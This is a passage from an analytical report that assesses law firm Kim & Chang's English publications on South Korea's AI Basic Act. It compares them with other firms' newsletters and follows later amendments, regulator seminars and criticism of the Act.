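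Her right to refuse the decision is less certain. Kim & Chang's lawyers say in the 2025 and 2026 chapters that it exists "in some cases", and the 2024 chapter ties it to decisions that materially affect a person's rights or obligations. A loan refusal may well have that effect. But Article 37-2 of PIPA excludes decisions based on consent, a legal requirement or a contract, and a lender can often rely on one of these. If her objection succeeded, the lender would have to make the decision another way but could still refuse the loan.

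The loan applicant also has rights under the Credit Information Act, which the Financial Services Commission enforces, so a lender answers to three regulators. The 2026 chapter lists the rights to know what credit information led to a refusal, to request an explanation of an automated assessment, and to object to it. According to the chapter, a more specific law prevails over PIPA. The applicant should therefore start with the Credit Information Act and use PIPA for anything it doesn't cover. Kim & Chang's lawyers list the two sets of rights separately and don't explain how they apply together to an automated loan decision.

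The AI Basic Act applies whether or not the applicant complains. The lender's system is likely to be high-impact because it makes the decision without a human, so the lender would have to give advance notice and take the high-impact measures, including a plan for explaining results. Both recent chapters go further and list explanations to "individuals affected by high-impact AI" among the obligations. But Article 34 requires a plan and doesn't set up a procedure for individual requests, so the applicant would do better to rely on the credit and data laws.

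The answer could change if the lender had bought the model from a software company. The lender might then be a User, like an employer that buys a hiring tool, and the software company would have the duties under the AI Basic Act. The applicant would still have her rights under PIPA and the Credit Information Act against the lender, because the lender handles her data and turned her down.

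## How far can an English-language reader rely on these publications?

Kim & Chang's competitors publish free English newsletters on the AI Basic Act that have mostly come out earlier and covered more. Kim & Chang's publications are useful alongside those newsletters, but a reader who relied only on Kim & Chang would miss a good deal.

### Speed and detail

Shin & Kim and Yulchon both wrote to English-speaking clients on 30 December 2024, four days after the Assembly passed the Act. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) goes through Articles 31 to 36 one by one, lists the violations that can lead to a fine, and compares the Act with the EU's. Yulchon's web page has one paragraph, and the substance is in an attached file. Kim & Chang's earliest known English text on the Act is its Chambers chapter of March 2025.

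Bae, Kim & Lee was the quickest to cover the drafts. It wrote about the draft Decree four days after MSIT released it, and about the draft notices and Guidelines six days after their release. The second newsletter covers all five Guidelines. It lists ten fields for high-impact AI and explains that MSIT would judge a system used in one of them by how likely and how severe the harm is, which rights are at stake, and how far the AI raises the risk above its existing level. The firm then began a series on individual guidelines, and Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) deals only with identifying high-impact AI.

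| Event | Kim & Chang | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Act passed, 26 December 2024 | Short passage in the Chambers chapter, 11 March 2025 | Shin & Kim and Yulchon, 30 December 2024 |
| Draft Decree, 8 September 2025 | None known | Bae, Kim & Lee, 12 September |
| Draft Guidelines, 17 September 2025 | None known | Bae, Kim & Lee, 23 September and 2 October |
| Act in force, 22 January 2026 | Newsletter, probably late January or February | Cooley, 27 January; Shin & Kim, no date shown |
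| Revised Decree proposed, 21 May 2026 | None known | Shin & Kim, 26 May, in Korean |

The newsletters on the Act's entry into force make the fairest comparison, because Kim & Chang and Shin & Kim were both writing for companies that had to comply at once. Shin & Kim's English text gives article numbers for the duties, the sanctions and the labelling exceptions. It also states the domestic agent rule correctly, so anyone who read both newsletters would have noticed that Kim & Chang's omits the size thresholds.

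Shin & Kim also gives more specific practical advice. It tells companies whose services use AI to transform content that users upload to work out how to fit the AI label and the privacy notice required by PIPA on a single screen. In its shortened newsletter, Kim & Chang tells companies to assess their risks and follow developments. The full version on the firm's site may well contain more, but readers who find the newsletter on Chambers or Legal 500 see only the short one.

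The other firms make mistakes as well. Bae, Kim & Lee's September newsletter gives the Act's effective date as 1 January 2026, three weeks too early. It also calls the deployer a "user" and the User an "end-user". Kim & Chang writes in its newsletter that the transparency duty applies to deployers and not "users", so someone reading both could easily think the two firms disagreed. Shin & Kim calls the AI business operator an "AI service provider". Before comparing two summaries, it is safest to check which Article 2 definition each writer means.

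### The translation and an outside analysis

The Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation is the best English source for the exact wording of the Act. It shows the Act as of 20 January 2026, so it includes the December 2025 amendment. The translation would not have settled the domestic agent question, though, because the thresholds are in the Decree. Shin & Kim's newsletter is the better source for those figures.

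*South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank on data protection, is best for understanding how the Act was designed and how it differs from the EU's. Importantly for foreign companies, the Forum thinks the Act may cover more conduct abroad than the EU's law does, because a company might be covered without ever putting an AI system on sale in Korea. The analysis also discusses the Act alongside the PIPC's work, including its suspension of new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025. But it predates the Decree and has none of the thresholds.

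Kim & Chang's newsletter is the most useful of these sources on the Regulatory Rationalization Roadmap, which the other firms' newsletters on the Act don't cover. It also identifies what changed between the draft and final versions of the transparency guideline, while Bae, Kim & Lee's newsletter covers only the draft's requirements.

### What has changed since the newsletter

The newsletter was already incomplete when it appeared. Kim & Chang's lawyers don't mention the December 2025 amendment in the shortened text.

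The amendment matters most to companies that sell to the Korean state. The Asia Business Daily reported that public bodies must give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services, and that the law provides a basis for exempting them from liability if an AI product causes damage. Shin & Kim explains that, under the proposed Decree, a product would qualify if the Korean AI promotion association confirmed that it uses AI or if MSIT named it in a public notice. A foreign supplier that didn't know about the confirmation procedure could lose a contract to a competitor that did.

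The government approved the revised Decree on 14 July 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026). Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions took effect on 21 July. These provisions support start-ups and research institutes, and help people who have difficulty using AI. In the proposed Decree, that group included job seekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the Seoul region.

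These changes aim to promote AI and widen access to it. They do not alter the duties in Articles 31 to 36, so most of the newsletter's information on compliance is as accurate in December 2026 as it was in January.

| Statement in the newsletter | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Act and Decree are in force, and the five Guidelines are final | Still true, but the government has revised the Decree |
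| Users have no transparency duty | Still true |
| Labels can be more flexible for output that stays inside a service | Still true, with no later revision known |
| Only operators that MSIT has already fined need a domestic agent | Wrong from the start |
| A task force will review the Act from February 2026 | A study group started in late March |
| The grace period lasts at least a year | Still true, but it could end as early as 22 January 2027 |

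The study group is probably the task force that the newsletter announced. ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) reports that the group has 50 members, divided into sections for academics and legal experts, industry, and civil society. In September a smaller working group began turning the study group's ideas into draft articles. It is also looking at AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and AI in robots and other machines. The group may write two versions of an article where opinions are sharply divided. MSIT planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026.

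Ahn (안, 2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, counted nine bills from Assembly members between 22 June and 3 August that would amend the Act. One, from the opposition politician Ahn Cheol-soo, would split the labelling duty, requiring developers to add a machine-readable mark and deployers to add a visible label. If it passed, the newsletter's statement that the transparency duty applies only to deployers would become plainly wrong. Another bill would drop the label where AI has only helped with simple editing, such as correcting colours.

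Two later decisions suggest where the government is heading. On 13 October the Cabinet approved an amendment that requires training data from government projects to go into a public collection called AI Hub, with exceptions for trade secrets, personal data, copyright and national security. ZDNet Korea's *정부사업으로 만든 AI 데이터 개방 확대* (2026) gives April 2027 as the amendment's start date. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee adopted principles for all future AI legislation. Under these principles, ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and should clarify the rules for companies rather than add duties. Defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act leaves out, may get their own law. The committee also wants fast legislation where misuse of AI endangers life or basic rights and existing law can't deal with it.

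A newsletter can go out of date quickly. According to the same report, ZDNet Korea's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (2026), members of the current Assembly had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's full four years. Most will never pass, but a company that last checked the law in January 2026 should check it again before the grace period ends.

### Seminars with the regulator

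Kim & Chang has more direct contact with MSIT than its newsletter suggests. On 25 September 2025, eight days after the draft Guidelines came out, the firm, the Korea Legislation Research Institute and the Korean Association for Information Law held a seminar on them and the draft Decree. Jung Wonjun, who heads the institute's AI legislation team, gave an overview. Two Kim & Chang lawyers then spoke, Ma Kyungtae on high-impact AI and Kim Yujin on transparency, investigations and sanctions.

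The Asia Business Daily's announcement also says that Kim Kyungman, MSIT's director-general for AI policy, was to discuss the drafts on a panel with the head of Google Korea, an executive from Naver, a researcher from the National Assembly's research service, academics, and another Kim & Chang lawyer. MSIT was still collecting comments on the drafts at the time.

The Act was in force by the second seminar, on 25 February 2026, and the subject had shifted to compliance. Shim Jiseob, a lawyer in MSIT's safety and reliability policy division, was to explain the Act's framework, and Ma was to speak on enforcement and how companies should respond. Ari Yoon, who co-wrote the firm's 2025 Chambers chapter, was to cover data protection law after recent hacking incidents. The announced panel included an executive from Nol Universe and a representative of the telecoms operators' association.

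These events can make the firm's publications more reliable. The Guidelines leave a lot to judgement, and lawyers who hear MSIT officials discuss borderline cases can learn how the ministry is likely to decide them. But the firm published the wrong rule on domestic agents despite its contact with the ministry, so that contact is no substitute for checking the Decree.

The contact may also tilt the firm's view towards that of regulated companies, because lawyers who mostly hear about the difficulties a rule causes companies may come to see the rule mainly in those terms. Neither announcement lists a speaker from a consumer group, a trade union or a civil society organisation. Min Chul Park, the first of the newsletter's seven authors, said the September seminar would be valuable "from a corporate perspective".

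There is no evidence that the seminars changed the law. MSIT did relax the labelling rules after September. In Bae, Kim & Lee's summary of the draft, ordinary output needed a label that both people and machines could read. The final rules accept a label that either can read. But the comments that the ministry took from many businesses and organisations over about four months could explain the change, as could the more than 70 consultations, some with civic groups, that it had already held by September.

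Career moves can create closer ties between the firm and regulators than seminars do. According to unconfirmed reports, Park spent four years at the communications regulator and a former Kim & Chang lawyer was appointed to the PIPC. Neither body administers the AI Basic Act, so even if the reports are correct, they are better evidence of the firm's knowledge of telecoms and data protection than of its access to MSIT.

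### Whose questions the newsletter answers

The newsletter is written for companies and investors and covers their concerns. It presents the Roadmap as a guide to government policy and advises "AI-related companies and investors" to work out how it will affect their business. It mentions human rights once, in the passage on the grace period. The other firms write for the same readers, and Shin & Kim's newsletter ends by inviting them to the firm's seminars. This focus is reasonable in writing for clients, but it leaves out most of the public argument over whether the Act protects people well enough.

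Part of that argument is about whether the Act regulates much at all. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the September 2025 draft of the Decree favored industry so heavily that the Act's regulatory side became "largely symbolic". It argues that the government weakened the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. Kim & Chang's lawyers describe the same delay as time for companies to adapt. The critics are mostly right about the first year, since MSIT is hardly fining anyone during the grace period and few current systems count as high-impact under the final Decree.

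Others ask who the Act leaves out. Yang (양승엽, 2025), a researcher at the Korea Labor Institute, points out that it has nothing on social security, where an AI system might help decide who receives a benefit. Yang wants the Decree to cover the subject and the national AI committee to include representatives of those affected. One of the nine bills would extend the definition of high-impact AI to systems that strongly influence how workers are assigned, given tasks and managed, which could help a courier whose platform uses AI to hand out deliveries. Another would add children to the groups that AI policy must protect.

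The newsletter omits safety questions about what very capable AI systems might do. One bill would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would require operators to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Both bills came months after the newsletter, so it could not have covered them. But it also omits the safety duties that the Act already places on high-performance AI.

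### Who cites the firm

No policy paper or academic article is known to cite Kim & Chang's publications on the Act. International organisations have gone to other firms for commentary. The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* quotes Junho Lee, a partner at Bae, Kim & Lee. Choi, Ko and colleagues, lawyers from Lee & Ko and the American firm Covington & Burling, wrote the IAPP's guide to Korean AI governance, *Global AI Governance South Korea*.

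The influence of Kim & Chang's publications is therefore undocumented. This is weak evidence that they have none, because researchers seldom cite client newsletters, preferring to cite the law itself. The firm could also have far more influence through private advice to clients or comments on draft rules, which researchers would be unlikely to cite.
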